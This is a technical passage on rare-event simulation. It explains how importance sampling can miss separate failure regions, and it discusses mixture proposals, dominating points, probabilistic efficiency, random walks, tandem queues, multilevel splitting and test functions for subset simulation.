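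For the linear threshold, the variance of the estimate is also known, which is rare even among solved systems. An estimate from 1,000 draws from the shifted proposal has a coefficient of variation of $\sqrt{3.5/1000}$, or 5.9%. The relative spread across runs and the tool's own error bar should both match this. Over 1,000 runs, about 950 (give or take 14) of the 95% confidence intervals should contain $10^{-3}$, so a count of 900 would mean that the intervals are too narrow.

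All three systems have one connected failure region, so they don't test whether an estimator can find several separate ones. Mode coverage is complete as soon as a single draw fails. The linear threshold is especially easy because lowering $g$ always moves a sample closer to failure. The sphere is harder. With two inputs and $r = 5.26$, a Gaussian centred on one point of the circle reaches only about a quarter of it in 100,000 draws, so its estimate will usually be about a quarter of the true probability. A Markov chain can still move around the circle to the rest of the failure region, but this becomes impractical when a wide safe zone separates one part from another. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) uses a version of the linear threshold with such a gap, where a second boundary on the opposite side of the origin doubles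 the failure probability to $2\Phi(-\beta)$.

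## Two opposite failure regions: how an unbiased estimator reports half the truth

With a single input, the two-sided threshold is simple enough to work out completely. An imaginary pipe bursts when it gets too hot and cracks when it gets too cold. Its temperature $u$, rescaled to a standard Gaussian, is the only input, and the performance function is

$$g(u) = \beta - |u|$$

With $\beta = 3.0902$, each side has a probability of $10^{-3}$, so the failure probability is $p = 2\Phi(-\beta) = 2\times10^{-3}$. There are two design points, a hot one at $\beta$ and a cold one at $-\beta$. Suppose an engineer finds only the hot one and centres a Gaussian proposal there with a standard deviation of 1. This proposal did very well on the one-sided threshold.

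### What a run reports

The importance weight is the same as in the one-sided problem, $w(u) = e^{-\beta u+\beta^2/2}$. To land on the cold side, a draw has to fall at least $2\beta$ below the centre of the proposal, which happens with probability

$$\Phi(-2\beta) = \Phi(-6.18) \approx 3.2\times10^{-10}$$

or about once in three billion draws. A run of 10,000 draws has roughly one chance in 313,000 of including a cold failure. In all other runs the estimator averages the weights of hot failures alone, and that average converges to $\Phi(-\beta) = 10^{-3}$. The relative variance of those weights is 3.5 per draw, so the error bar after 10,000 draws is $\sqrt{3.5/10{,}000}$, or 1.9%. The engineer reads off a 95% interval of about $0.96\times10^{-3}$ to $1.04\times10^{-3}$. The true value is more than fifty error bars away.

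Crude Monte Carlo with 10,000 draws would produce about 20 failures, half of them cold. Its estimate would be much closer to the truth, even though its relative standard error would be 22% rather than 1.9%.

### How the average can still be right

The estimator is still unbiased, because the missing half of the probability comes from runs that almost never happen. A draw exactly at $-\beta$ has a weight of $e^{3\beta^2/2}$, about 1.66 million, and colder draws weigh even more. The average weight on the cold side is $10^{-3}/(3.2\times10^{-10})$, or 3.1 million. In a run of 10,000 draws, one draw of average weight therefore adds about 313 to the estimate, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Since this happens in one run in 313,000, it adds the missing 0.001 to the long-run average.

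These huge weights dominate the variance. For the cold side, the second-moment calculation from the one-sided threshold gives

$$E_q\!\left[\mathbf 1_{u\le-\beta}\,w^2\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{-\beta}\varphi(u)\,e^{-\beta u+\beta^2/2}\,du = e^{\beta^2}\int_{-\infty}^{-\beta}\varphi(u+\beta)\,du = \frac{e^{\beta^2}}{2} \approx 7{,}017$$

The last integral covers the lower half of a Gaussian centred on $-\beta$, which gives the factor of one half. The hot side contributes only $4.49\times10^{-6}$. Dividing the total by $p^2 = 4\times10^{-6}$ gives a relative variance of about $1.75\times10^9$ per draw, compared with $(1-p)/p = 499$ for crude Monte Carlo. By this measure, reaching a 10% error takes 175 billion draws from the shifted proposal and about 50,000 from the original distribution.

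### Why nothing in the output looks wrong

The sample variance is also unbiased, and it fails for the same reason as the estimate. Its long-run average is correct only because of the runs that include a cold draw. In all other runs, it gives a relative variance of about 3.5, which is too small by a factor of 500 million.

Many programs also print an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted draws that would be as informative as the weighted ones. For the failing draws it is

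$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ divided by one plus the sample's relative variance, so it cannot detect anything that the sample variance misses. With 10,000 draws from the hot proposal, it is about 2,200, which looks healthy. Putting the true moments into the same formula gives $5.7\times10^{-6}$.

The largest-weight diagnostic of Chatterjee and Diaconis does no better. On the hot side no weight exceeds $e^{-\beta^2/2} = 0.0084$, and the failing weights in a run of 10,000 draws add up to about 10, so the largest accounts for less than a thousandth of the total. Checking whether the weights of all draws, safe and failing, average 1 is impractical. The cold side contributes only 0.001 to that average, while a single weight has a standard deviation of 118, so it would take about 14 billion draws to reduce the standard error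 to 0.001.

A longer run makes the error bar narrower around the wrong value:

| Draws | Typical estimate | Error bar | Distance from the truth, in error bars | Chance of any cold draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-3}$ | 1.9% | 54 | 0.0003% |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.19% | 540 | 0.03% |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-3}$ | 0.019% | 5,400 | 3% |

At $10^{10}$ draws, the engineer can expect about three cold failures, and the standard error is still 42% of the true value. Splitting the work into many short runs doesn't help. Ten thousand runs of 10,000 draws together have the same 3% chance of including a cold failure. Without one, their estimates scatter by 1.9%, as the error bars predict, so comparing the spread across runs with the error bar within each run doesn't reveal the problem.

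A different method would probably expose the problem in this case. Subset simulation begins with ordinary draws, and of the hundred most extreme in a thousand, about fifty are hot and fifty cold, so both sides survive the first level. (A piecewise-linear test function can mislead subset simulation in its turn.)

### Mixing two proposals

The standard remedy is a mixture proposal. For each draw, the computer flips a fair coin and samples from a Gaussian centred on $\beta$ or on $-\beta$. The density is the average of the two, and the weight becomes

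$$w(u) = \frac{e^{\beta^2/2}}{\cosh(\beta u)} \le 2\,e^{-\beta|u|+\beta^2/2}$$

The inequality holds because $\cosh x$ is at least $e^{|x|}/2$. On each side, the weight is therefore at most twice what it would be under a proposal aimed at that side alone. Each side contributes at most $2\times4.49\times10^{-6}$ to the second moment, so the two together contribute at most $1.80\times10^{-5}$. Dividing by $p^2$ and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of at most 3.5, the same as for the one-sided problem. About 350 draws are enough for a 10% error.

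The split need not be even. If only 10% of the draws come from the cold proposal, the relative variance is about 11.5. With 1% it is 112, still well below the 499 of crude Monte Carlo. An engineer who suspects that a region may matter can therefore cover it with a small share of the draws. In one dimension, a single wide Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.4 also works, with a relative variance of about 11.

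All of these need some idea of where the second region lies. Choi and Glynn discuss a mixture that doesn't need this. It takes half the draws from the shifted proposal and half from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 2. For the pipe, the relative variance falls from 1.75 billion to about 501, which is practically the same as for crude Monte Carlo. The mixture avoids the enormous variance but loses the whole advantage of importance sampling, and it can find only the regions that crude Monte Carlo would find with half as many draws.

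### Dominating points

With more inputs and a more complicated boundary, the engineer has to decide how many proposals to mix. The classical answer uses dominating points. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines these as points on the boundary of the failure region, each of which covers part of the space beyond it. For standard Gaussian inputs, a point $a$ covers everything on the far side of the flat surface that passes through $a$ at right angles to the line from the origin to $a$. The points in a dominating set together cover the whole failure region, and removing any of them would leave part of it uncovered. The pipe has two dominating points, $\beta$ and $-\beta$, and the footbridge has $(4,0)$ and $(0,4.5)$. The dominating point nearest the origin is the design point.

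A mixture that includes every dominating point bounds the weights of failing draws. If a failing draw lies in the part of the failure region covered by $a$, and $a$ has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the draw's weight is at most $e^{-\|a\|^2/2}/\alpha$. For the pipe with an even split, this bound is 0.017. Without the cold point, weights on the cold side start at 1.66 million.

This argument is why the textbook recipe includes every dominating point. The recipe is judged by asymptotic efficiency, which requires the relative variance to grow more slowly than any power of $1/p$ as failures become rarer. Bai and colleagues give an example where leaving out even a much less likely point violates this requirement. Failure lies above $t$ or below $-2t$, and the proposal is centred on $t$. As $t$ grows, the relative variance increases roughly as the cube of $1/p$, compared with only $1/p$ for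 crude Monte Carlo.

### When a missed region does no harm

Bai and colleagues nevertheless argue that this standard is too strict, and a change to the pipe shows why. Suppose we make the pipe more tolerant of cold by moving the lower threshold from $-3.0902$ to $-5$, and keep the hot proposal. The cold side then has a probability of only $2.9\times10^{-7}$, so the total is $1.0003\times10^{-3}$, and a run that draws no cold failures misses about 0.03% of it. The estimate is still very good, because that shortfall is far smaller than the sampling error of 1.9% with 10,000 draws.

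Its theoretical variance is still dreadful. With the lower threshold at $-c$, the cold side adds $e^{\beta^2}\Phi(\beta-c)$ to the second moment. At $c=5$ this is about 394, which gives a relative variance of 390 million, against 999 for crude Monte Carlo. Other positions of the threshold show how little the variance has to do with the error of an ordinary run:

| Lower threshold | True failure probability | Share missed | Relative variance per draw |
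|---|---|---|---|
| $-3.0902$ | $2.000\times10^{-3}$ | 50% | $1.75\times10^{9}$ |
| $-3.5$ | $1.233\times10^{-3}$ | 19% | $3.15\times10^{9}$ |
| $-4$ | $1.032\times10^{-3}$ | 3.1% | $2.39\times10^{9}$ |
| $-5$ | $1.0003\times10^{-3}$ | 0.03% | $3.94\times10^{8}$ |

From the first row to the second, the estimate improves greatly, but the variance nearly doubles. From the first row to the last, the missed share falls by a factor of more than 1,700, while the variance falls by a factor of only 4.5.

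The variance is misleading because it includes draws too rare to occur in any feasible run. Textbooks use Chebyshev's inequality to get a sample size from the variance, since it guarantees that a small variance makes a large error unlikely. But an enormous variance doesn't make a large error likely, because it may come entirely from an event with a chance of one in a trillion. Bai and colleagues therefore judge an estimator by its relative error in all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs, instead of by its variance. They call it strongly probabilistically efficient if this error shrinks to zero as failures become rarer, with a number of draws that grows more slowly than any power of $1/p$. It is weakly probabilistically efficient if the error merely stays below 100%.

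They split the failure region into a part that the proposal covers, with probability $p_1$, and a missed part with probability $p_2$. Let $V_1$ be the relative variance for the covered part alone, and $\tilde p_2$ the chance that a single draw from the proposal lands in the missed part. Then, in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs,

$$\frac{|\hat p-p|}{p} \le \sqrt{\frac{V_1}{n\,(\varepsilon-n\tilde p_2)}}+\frac{p_2}{p}$$

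The proof is short. The chance that any of the $n$ draws lands in the missed part is at most $n\tilde p_2$. If none does, the estimator is estimating $p_1$, so Chebyshev's inequality applies with the modest variance $V_1$, and the shortfall is the missed share $p_2/p$. For the pipe with 10,000 draws and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 8.4% when the lower threshold is $-5$ and 58% when it is $-\beta$. The sampling term is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the missed share.

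### How much the new criterion promises

Bai and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with finitely many dominating points, a proposal centred on the nearest one is strongly efficient, provided no other is equally near. The result matters most when finding every dominating point is impractical. One of their examples is a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits, where failure means that random noise on the 784 pixels changes its answer. After a week of computing, they had found 100 dominating points, and more remained. Yet the estimates barely changed as the mixture grew from one point to 41, and they agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever crude Monte Carlo was feasible. Estimates with and without the second point also nearly agreed on a counterexample that Glasserman and Wang had built to show that one-point proposals are unreliable.

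The theorem is about a limit, though, and engineers work at a fixed level of rarity. With thresholds at $3.09$ and $-3.5$, the hot point is the only nearest one, so the theorem applies, but the estimate still misses 19% of the failure probability. Doubling both thresholds reduces the missed share to 0.4%, but the failure probability is then $3\times10^{-10}$.

Weak efficiency is a much weaker guarantee. Bai and colleagues defend it by arguing that the right order of magnitude can be enough for a very small probability. That is fair for the symmetric pipe, where reporting half the true probability is an error of only 0.3 orders of magnitude. But under their theorem an estimator is weakly efficient whenever the covered share stays above zero, so one that always reports a thousandth of the true probability, an error of 99.9%, is weakly efficient too.

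The symmetric test case is a random walk of ten Gaussian steps, which fails if its running total ever goes too far in either direction. A proposal aimed at one side estimated the failure probability at $3.18\times10^{-4}$, with a 95% interval of plus or minus $0.18\times10^{-4}$. A mixture over the dominating points on both sides gave $6.15\times10^{-4}$, with a wider interval of plus or minus $0.47\times10^{-4}$. At six levels of rarity, the one-sided estimate was between 47% and 52% of the mixture estimate. Choosing the estimate with the narrower interval would have meant choosing the wrong one.

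When the same walk could fail in only one direction, leaving out dominating points did much less harm. At the least rare level, about a quarter of the probability lay outside the part assigned to the nearest dominating point, but the one-point estimate was $3.11\times10^{-4}$ and the ten-point estimate $3.20\times10^{-4}$. The two were close because the other parts were near enough for around 1% of the draws to land in them. The estimator misses a region only if the draws don't reach it, whether or not the region's dominating point is in the mixture. At some levels, the one-point estimator's nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the reference value only about 89% of the time, though the full mixture's coverage also fell short at several levels, once to 86%.

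Bai and colleagues present their criterion as a complement to the variance and advise using every dominating point when all of them can be found. Their guarantee also requires that the run not be too long, which is an odd condition for a Monte Carlo method. Choi and Glynn explain what happens as the sample grows, using systems that fail when an average of Gaussian variables is above one threshold or below a more distant one. The estimator's accuracy first improves in the usual way, then stalls when the unexplored side becomes the main source of error, and improves again only once draws begin to reach that side. During the stall, crude Monte Carlo becomes more accurate than the estimator. For the pipe with its lower threshold at $-5$, the stall begins at around 40 million draws and crude Monte Carlo catches up at around 12 billion, so few people would run it long enough to notice. For the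 symmetric pipe, crude Monte Carlo is ahead after only about 2,000 draws.

### The share that no run can measure

The decisive quantity is therefore $p_2/p$, the share of the failure probability in regions that the draws do not reach. No diagnostic can determine it from the run. Suppose the engineer uses the same random numbers to test three pipes, one that cracks below $-3.09$, one that cracks below $-5$ and one that never cracks on the low side. Unless a draw falls below $-3.09$, all three runs produce the same failures, weights, estimate and error bar. Any diagnostic computed from that output has the same value for all three pipes, although the estimate is half the true failure probability for the first and almost exactly right for the others.

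Only knowledge from outside the sample can separate them. On a solved system, the builder calculates $p_1$ and $p_2$ from the formula. For other systems, Bai and colleagues note that finding even the limiting share typically requires an exact asymptotic formula for the probability, which exists for relatively few problems. Sometimes a bound is enough. For example, a proof that the pipe never fails between $-5$ and $\beta$ would limit the missed probability to $\Phi(-5)$, whatever happens at colder temperatures. This reasoning is much weaker with many inputs. If a system with a thousand standard Gaussian inputs is safe everywhere within a distance of 5 from the origin, the missed probability could still be almost anything, because nearly all draws lie much further out.

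## Random walks and queues: several routes to failure over time

Many systems fail through a sequence of small events. A queue overflows after many arrivals with too few departures, and an insurer goes bankrupt after a series of claims. The uncertain inputs are the individual steps, and their number can vary between simulations. If each step depends only on the current state, a recursion or a set of linear equations gives the exact failure probability.

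### The gambler's ruin

A gambler who starts with one coin wins a coin with probability 0.3 in each round and loses one with probability 0.7. The rare event is reaching 20 coins before losing everything. (In the earlier notation, $g$ is 20 minus the largest number of coins held.) Let $h(k)$ be the chance of success with $k$ coins in hand. The next round leads to either $k+1$ or $k-1$ coins, so

$$h(k) = 0.3\,h(k+1) + 0.7\,h(k-1), \qquad h(0)=0,\quad h(20)=1$$

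The solution is $h(k) = (r^k-1)/(r^{20}-1)$ with $r = 7/3$, which gives $h(1) = 5.83\times10^{-8}$. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 1.7 billion games for a 10% error.

Suppose the simulation swaps the two probabilities, so that the gambler wins 70% of the rounds. Each win multiplies the importance weight by $3/7$ and each loss multiplies it by $7/3$. A game that gets from 1 coin to 20 has 19 more wins than losses, however long it lasts, so every successful game has the same weight, $(3/7)^{19} = 1.02\times10^{-7}$. The swapped game succeeds with probability 0.571, and multiplying this by the weight gives the original game's success probability, $5.83\times10^{-8}$. The estimate varies only with how many games succeed, so the relative variance per game is $(1-0.571)/0.571 = 0.75$, and 75 games are enough for a 10% error.

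The swap works so well because it produces games much like those that succeed under the true odds. In those successful games, a gambler with $k$ coins wins the next round with probability $0.3\,h(k+1)/h(k)$, which is 1 with one coin, 0.79 with two, 0.71 with five and about 0.70 after that. A proposal with exactly these probabilities would give an estimate with zero variance. The swapped game differs from that proposal mainly because the gambler can still go broke.

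The general rule, from large deviations theory, is to sample along the most likely route to failure. The theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink and how those events happen. For a walk whose steps $Y$ are negative on average, one finds the positive number $\alpha$ for which $E[e^{\alpha Y}] = 1$ and multiplies the probability of each step by $e^{\alpha Y}$. In the gambler's case $e^\alpha = 7/3$, which swaps the step probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Dieker and Mandjes (2003), in *On Asymptotically Efficient Simulation Of Large Deviation Probabilities*, trace the proof that this works to a 1976 paper by David Siegmund on a walk that must exceed a high level before falling below a fixed lower one.

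Pushing harder than the rule prescribes makes the estimate worse. If the simulated gambler wins 90% of the rounds, eight games in nine succeed, but the weights no longer agree. Each extra pair of one win and one loss now multiplies the weight by $0.21/0.09 = 2.33$, so a long, wandering game can have an enormous weight. The second moment $m(k)$ of the estimator satisfies an equation much like the one for $h$. With a simulated winning probability of $s$,

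$$m(k) = \frac{0.3^2}{s}\,m(k+1) + \frac{0.7^2}{1-s}\,m(k-1), \qquad m(0)=0,\quad m(20)=1$$

The solution gives a relative variance of 0.75 for $s = 0.7$ and about 200 for $s = 0.5$. Above $s = 0.78$, the sum over all possible games diverges and the variance is infinite. At $s = 0.9$, typical successful games include only two or three losses and have weights of around $10^{-8}$ or less, so most estimates are too low.

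### When the likeliest route is not the only one

Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, proved that the rule itself can fail badly. In their examples, the rare event can happen in more than one way, and the variance may fall more slowly than crude Monte Carlo's, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite.

A walk of $n$ standard Gaussian steps is simple enough to show the first two problems. It fails if the average step is at least $a$ or at most $-b$, where $b$ is larger than $a$. The likeliest route is a steady climb, so the rule gives every simulated step a mean of $a$. This is the two-sided threshold again, with limits at $a\sqrt n$ and $-b\sqrt n$, and the neglected lower side adds

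$$e^{na^2}\,\Phi\!\left(-(b-a)\sqrt n\right) \approx e^{\,n\left[a^2-(b-a)^2/2\right]}$$

to the second moment. Dupuis and Wang (2005), in *Subsolutions of an Isaacs equation and efficient schemes for importance sampling*, tested a repaired estimator on the case $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.25$. The table compares the variance of one draw under the unrepaired rule with that of crude Monte Carlo, and the last column gives their repaired estimates from 20,000 draws.

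| Steps | Exact probability | Share from the lower side | Variance, rule | Variance, crude | Repaired estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2.90\times10^{-2}$ | 21% | 17 | 0.028 | $2.87\times10^{-2}$ |
| 200 | $2.54\times10^{-3}$ | 8% | 715 | 0.0025 | $2.50\times10^{-3}$ |
| 500 | $3.88\times10^{-6}$ | 0.3% | 64 million | $3.9\times10^{-6}$ | $3.92\times10^{-6}$ |

By the formula above, the variance under the rule grows as failure becomes rarer whenever $b$ is less than about $2.41a$. If $b$ is between $2.41a$ and $2.73a$, the variance falls, but more slowly than that of crude Monte Carlo. The fixed proposal is asymptotically efficient only when $b$ is at least $3a$, which agrees with the necessary and sufficient condition that Dieker and Mandjes derived for proposals of this kind. They also built an example in which the best proposal of this kind has exactly the same difficulties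 as crude Monte Carlo.

As with the unequal pipe, an ordinary run can still be accurate despite the huge variance at 500 steps, because it misses only the 0.3% from the lower side.

Infinite variance appears in a two-dimensional walk that Dupuis and Wang took from Glasserman and Wang. Think of an insurer with two independent lines of business. In each period, each line pays a random claim, exponentially distributed with mean 1, and collects a fixed premium, 2 for the first line and 2.3 for the second. (Dupuis and Wang print the second number as 3, but their exact values fit 2.3.) The insurer fails if the accumulated loss of either line ever exceeds $z$. For a single line with premium $c$ the exact probability is

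$$P(\text{loss ever exceeds } z) = (1-\gamma)\,e^{-\gamma z}, \qquad\text{where } 1-\gamma = e^{-c\gamma} \text{ and } \gamma>0$$

This gives $\gamma_1 = 0.797$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.862$. At $z = 10$ the first line fails with probability $7.04\times10^{-5}$ and the second with probability $2.47\times10^{-5}$, for a total of $9.51\times10^{-5}$.

The first line is more likely to fail, so the rule enlarges its claims and leaves the second line alone. The weight of a draw is then $e^{-\gamma_1 S_1}$, where $S_1$ is the first line's accumulated loss when the insurer fails. If the second line causes the failure after many periods in which the first line made money, $S_1$ is far below zero and the weight is very large. Under the true distribution, the chance that the second line fails as late as period $n$ is multiplied by about 0.63 with each period, while the average of $e^{-\gamma_1 S_1}$ is multiplied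 by 2.74. The product grows without limit, so the variance is infinite. Yet more than half of all runs of 20,000 draws contain no failure of the second line, and their estimates are about $7.0\times10^{-5}$, which is 26% too low.

### Repairs that keep the less likely routes

For each of their examples, Glasserman and Wang constructed an alternative estimator that gives explicit weight to the less likely routes, and proved that it is efficient. For the insurer, an even mixture does this: each run enlarges the claims of either the first line or the second. The weight becomes

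$$w = \frac{2}{e^{\gamma_1 S_1}+e^{\gamma_2 S_2}}$$

Whichever line fails, its term in the denominator is at least $e^{\gamma_1 z}$, so no weight exceeds $2e^{-\gamma_1 z}$. The relative variance is at most 6.3 at $z = 10$ and stays below 9 however large $z$ becomes.

Dupuis and Wang instead make the choice again at every step. If chance has taken the simulated walk towards the less likely threshold, their proposal becomes more likely to aim the next step there. A fixed proposal keeps pushing such a walk the other way, and the weight grows with every step against the push. For the insurer at $z = 10$, 20,000 draws gave an estimate of $9.56\times10^{-5}$ with a standard error of about 1%. At $z = 30$ the estimate was $9.31\times10^{-12}$, and the exact value is $9.24\times10^{-12}$.

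For these two walks, a mixture chosen once per run is easier to program than a proposal that depends on the current state, and it also has a good guarantee. State-dependent proposals become more useful in queueing networks, where problems can build up along a boundary during a run.

### Two queues in series

Customers arrive at random with rate $\lambda$, wait for service at one server, move on to a second server and then leave. The service times are exponential with rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. The rare event is that the total number of customers reaches $n$ before the system is empty again. Kroese and Nicola, in *Efficient simulation of a tandem Jackson network*, call this network a convenient reference model for testing rare-event methods.

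Suppose the rates add up to 1, so that they are also the probabilities of the next event. With $z_1$ and $z_2$ customers at the two servers, the chance of overflow satisfies

$$h(z_1,z_2) = \lambda\,h(z_1+1,z_2)+\mu_1\,h(z_1-1,z_2+1)+\mu_2\,h(z_1,z_2-1)$$

A service event at an empty queue changes nothing, so the corresponding term is $h(z_1,z_2)$. The boundary values are 0 for the empty system and 1 at $n$ customers. For $n = 20$ this gives 209 linear equations. Dupuis, Sezer and Wang (2007), in *Dynamic Importance Sampling for Queueing Networks*, solved them for $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 0.45$ and obtained a probability of $6.0\times10^{-12}$, starting from the moment the first customer has arrived. If a tester counted an idle event in the empty system as a return to empty, the answer would be one tenth as large.

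With only one server, the number of customers changes like a gambler's fortune, and the rule swaps the arrival and service rates. In 1989, Parekh and Walrand proposed swapping the arrival rate with the slower service rate when there are two servers. This performed well in some of their experiments, but Glasserman and Kou proved in 1995 that it is asymptotically efficient only for some rates. It can fail, for example, when the two servers are almost equally fast and arrivals are infrequent. Later work showed that the variance can be infinite, and Dupuis and colleagues deliberately chose rates for which it is.

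The cause is the boundary where the second queue is empty. Under the swap, each arrival multiplies the weight by $0.1/0.45$ and each service at the second server multiplies it by $0.45/0.1 = 4.5$. Away from the boundaries these factors cancel, as they did for the gambler, because each departure removes a customer that an arrival added. An idle event at the second server also multiplies the weight by 4.5, but no customer leaves, so the path doesn't need another arrival, whose factor would cancel the increase. In the equation for the second moment, each idle event contributes a factor of $0.45^2/0.1 = 2.025$, so a string of $k$ idle events contributes $2.025^k$, and the sum over all $k$ is infinite.

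Dupuis and colleagues use different rates in different places:

| Location | Arrival | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates everywhere | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Both queues occupied | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Second queue empty | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| System nearly empty | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the second queue is empty, the arrival rate swaps with the first server's rate. The second server keeps its true rate, so idle events there no longer change the weight. The proposal blends the three sets of rates smoothly. In one tested setting with $n = 20$, the boundary set makes up about 98% of the blend when the second queue is empty and less than 3% once it holds one customer, as long as the first queue is not nearly empty.

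They derived the blend from an imaginary game in which one player chooses the proposal to keep the second moment small and an opponent chooses the path to make it large. Against the simple swap, the opponent steers the path along the boundary, where idle events accumulate. To design a good proposal, it is enough to find a function that satisfies certain inequalities inside the state space and on its boundaries, without solving the game exactly. The function's value at the empty state then gives a guaranteed rate at which the second moment falls.

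Six estimates at $n = 20$, each from 20,000 runs, ranged from $5.5\times10^{-12}$ to $6.3\times10^{-12}$, with standard errors of about 3% to 8%. At $n = 50$ the estimate was $3.75\times10^{-31}$, and the exact value is $3.80\times10^{-31}$. Very thin boundary regions made the results worse, so the blend needs some tuning.

Choi and Glynn object that state-dependent proposals are hard to implement, while Dupuis and colleagues report that theirs runs practically as fast as the fixed swap. Both can be right, because the extra computation is small but implementing the method requires first working out which boundary causes problems. Buijsrogge, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2019), in *Importance sampling for non-Markovian tandem queues using subsolutions*, extended the approach to queues in series with general arrival and service times, and proved it efficient under a mild conjecture. In those queues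 the chance of the next event also depends on how long the current service has lasted, so a small set of linear equations no longer provides a reference value.

### Splitting and the choice of levels

Multilevel splitting simulates the process under its true probabilities, so it needs no importance weights. It divides the route to failure into levels, much as subset simulation does for static inputs. Whenever a path first reaches a new level, the program replaces it with several copies that continue independently. The estimated failure probability is the number of copies that fail, divided by the number of original paths and by the number of copies per path at each level.

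Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, showed that this simple method also depends on the likely route, because the most likely path to each intermediate level has to coincide with the most likely path to failure. Otherwise the copies start from places off that path.

An invented system with one intermediate level shows the effect. Paths reach the level at point A with probability $10^{-2}$ and then fail with probability $10^{-6}$. They reach it at point B with probability $10^{-5}$ and then fail with probability 0.1. The failure probability is $1.01\times10^{-6}$, and 99% of it goes through B. In a run with 10,000 original paths, about 100 reach A, but nine runs in ten have no paths that reach B. With enough copies, those runs all give estimates close to $10^{-8}$. The remaining runs give about $10^{-5}$,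 ten times too high.

Glasserman and colleagues call this apparent bias. The estimator is unbiased, but they prove that when the levels are wrong in this way, its estimates will, with high probability, look too low even after many runs. They tested it on two queues in series, where the rare event was both queues becoming long at once, and compared the estimates with exact values from linear equations. Each simulation ran for 16 hours and covered about 12 billion events. In one version, the first queue typically has to overshoot and then drain while the second fills up, so the levels did not match the likely route. For the rarest events in that version, one estimate was five orders of magnitude too low.

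In the other version both queues build up together, and the levels did follow the likely route. The estimates were much better, but for a rare enough event the 99% confidence interval was still far from the exact value. Levels that follow the likely route are therefore necessary but not always sufficient. The number of copies also matters, because the paths die out if there are too few and the work grows exponentially if there are too many. In the gambler's ruin problem the levels cannot be wrong, since every path enters the level of ten coins with exactly ten coins. Passing this test shows that a splitting program counts copies correctly, but it doesn't test the program's choice of levels.

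### How wrong a proposal can be

A real proposal will rarely follow the likely route exactly. Choi and Glynn proved what an estimator converges to when the proposal is imperfect and the sample is too small. They consider the average of $n$ independent steps and let the number of draws grow as $e^{rn}$, so $r$ measures the computing effort. On a logarithmic scale, the estimator then gives the probability of a smaller event, which includes only the failures that the proposal is likely to produce at least once in that many draws. This event expands as $r$ grows, and the estimate is right only once the event includes the likeliest failures.

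Gaussian steps make the result concrete. If the simulated steps have mean $\theta$, a budget of $e^{rn}$ draws reaches averages within about $\sqrt{2r}$ of $\theta$. To estimate the chance that the average is at least $a$, one therefore needs roughly

$$m \approx e^{\,n(\theta-a)^2/2}$$

draws, which matches the general sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis. Too small a $\theta$ and too large a $\theta$ cost about the same, but they fail differently. With too little push, the estimate is zero until the budget is large enough. With too much push, failures are plentiful from the start, but they are the wrong ones.

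With 100 steps and a threshold of 0.5, the exact probability is $2.87\times10^{-7}$. If each simulated step has mean 1, practically every draw ends in failure, but a run of 1,000 draws typically gives an estimate more than 10,000 times too low. According to the formula, the run needs around 270,000 draws. The largest-weight diagnostic would help here, unlike with the insurer's missing second line, because a single draw usually supplies most of the total.

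A proposal can also fail when its steps have the right mean but the wrong distribution. In one of Choi and Glynn's experiments, the steps were exponential with mean 1 and the threshold was 1.3. They compared an exponential proposal with a Gaussian one, both with mean 1.3. With the same number of draws, the Gaussian proposal gave much lower estimates.

### What a solved process can test

A solved process tests how an estimator reaches the failure region as well as whether it finds it, which is all a static test function checks. The route matters because two paths can end in the same failing state and have very different weights. This exposes faults that the earlier systems cannot produce. For the gambler and the two queues, some plausible proposals give estimates with infinite variance because a run can last indefinitely. On a static Gaussian threshold, a Gaussian proposal with the original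 spread always gives finite variance, wherever it is centered.

The equations also give the failure probability $h$ from every state, and with it the perfect proposal, so a tester can see in which states another proposal differs from the perfect one. For the queues, the perfect probability of an arrival in state $(z_1,z_2)$ is $\lambda\,h(z_1+1,z_2)/h(z_1,z_2)$. The second-moment equations give the estimator's exact variance under any proposal that depends only on the current state, so a tester can check error bars as on the linear threshold.

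Some processes have no such equations, and their reference values need more care. Dupuis and Wang list a "theoretical value" for a walk that has to rise above a barrier and then finish below a lower level, but that value comes from a billion draws of the same scheme they are testing. Comparing estimates with that value would not reveal a route that the scheme always misses. A numerical recursion that computes the walk's probability density step by step would have been an independent check.

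The main limitation of exact equations is that large systems need too many of them. Two queues with room for 50 customers in total lead to 1,274 equations, which any computer can solve. Ten queues in series with the same total room lead to about 63 billion.

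## Unequal and equal failure regions: two functions that mislead subset simulation

Multilevel splitting goes wrong when its levels do not follow the likely route to failure. Subset simulation takes its levels from the performance function, so an awkwardly shaped function can misdirect it in the same way, even with only two inputs. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, built several such functions to find where the method fails. Two of them have since become test problems for new estimators. One has a large and a small failure region, and the other has four of equal size.

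### The piecewise-linear function

The inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, and the performance function is $g = \min(g_1, g_2)$ with

$$g_1 = \begin{cases} 0.85 - 0.1\,u_1 & u_1 \le 3.5\\ 4 - u_1 & u_1 > 3.5\end{cases} \qquad g_2 = \begin{cases} 2.3 - u_2 & u_2 \le 2\\ 0.5 - 0.1\,u_2 & u_2 > 2\end{cases}$$

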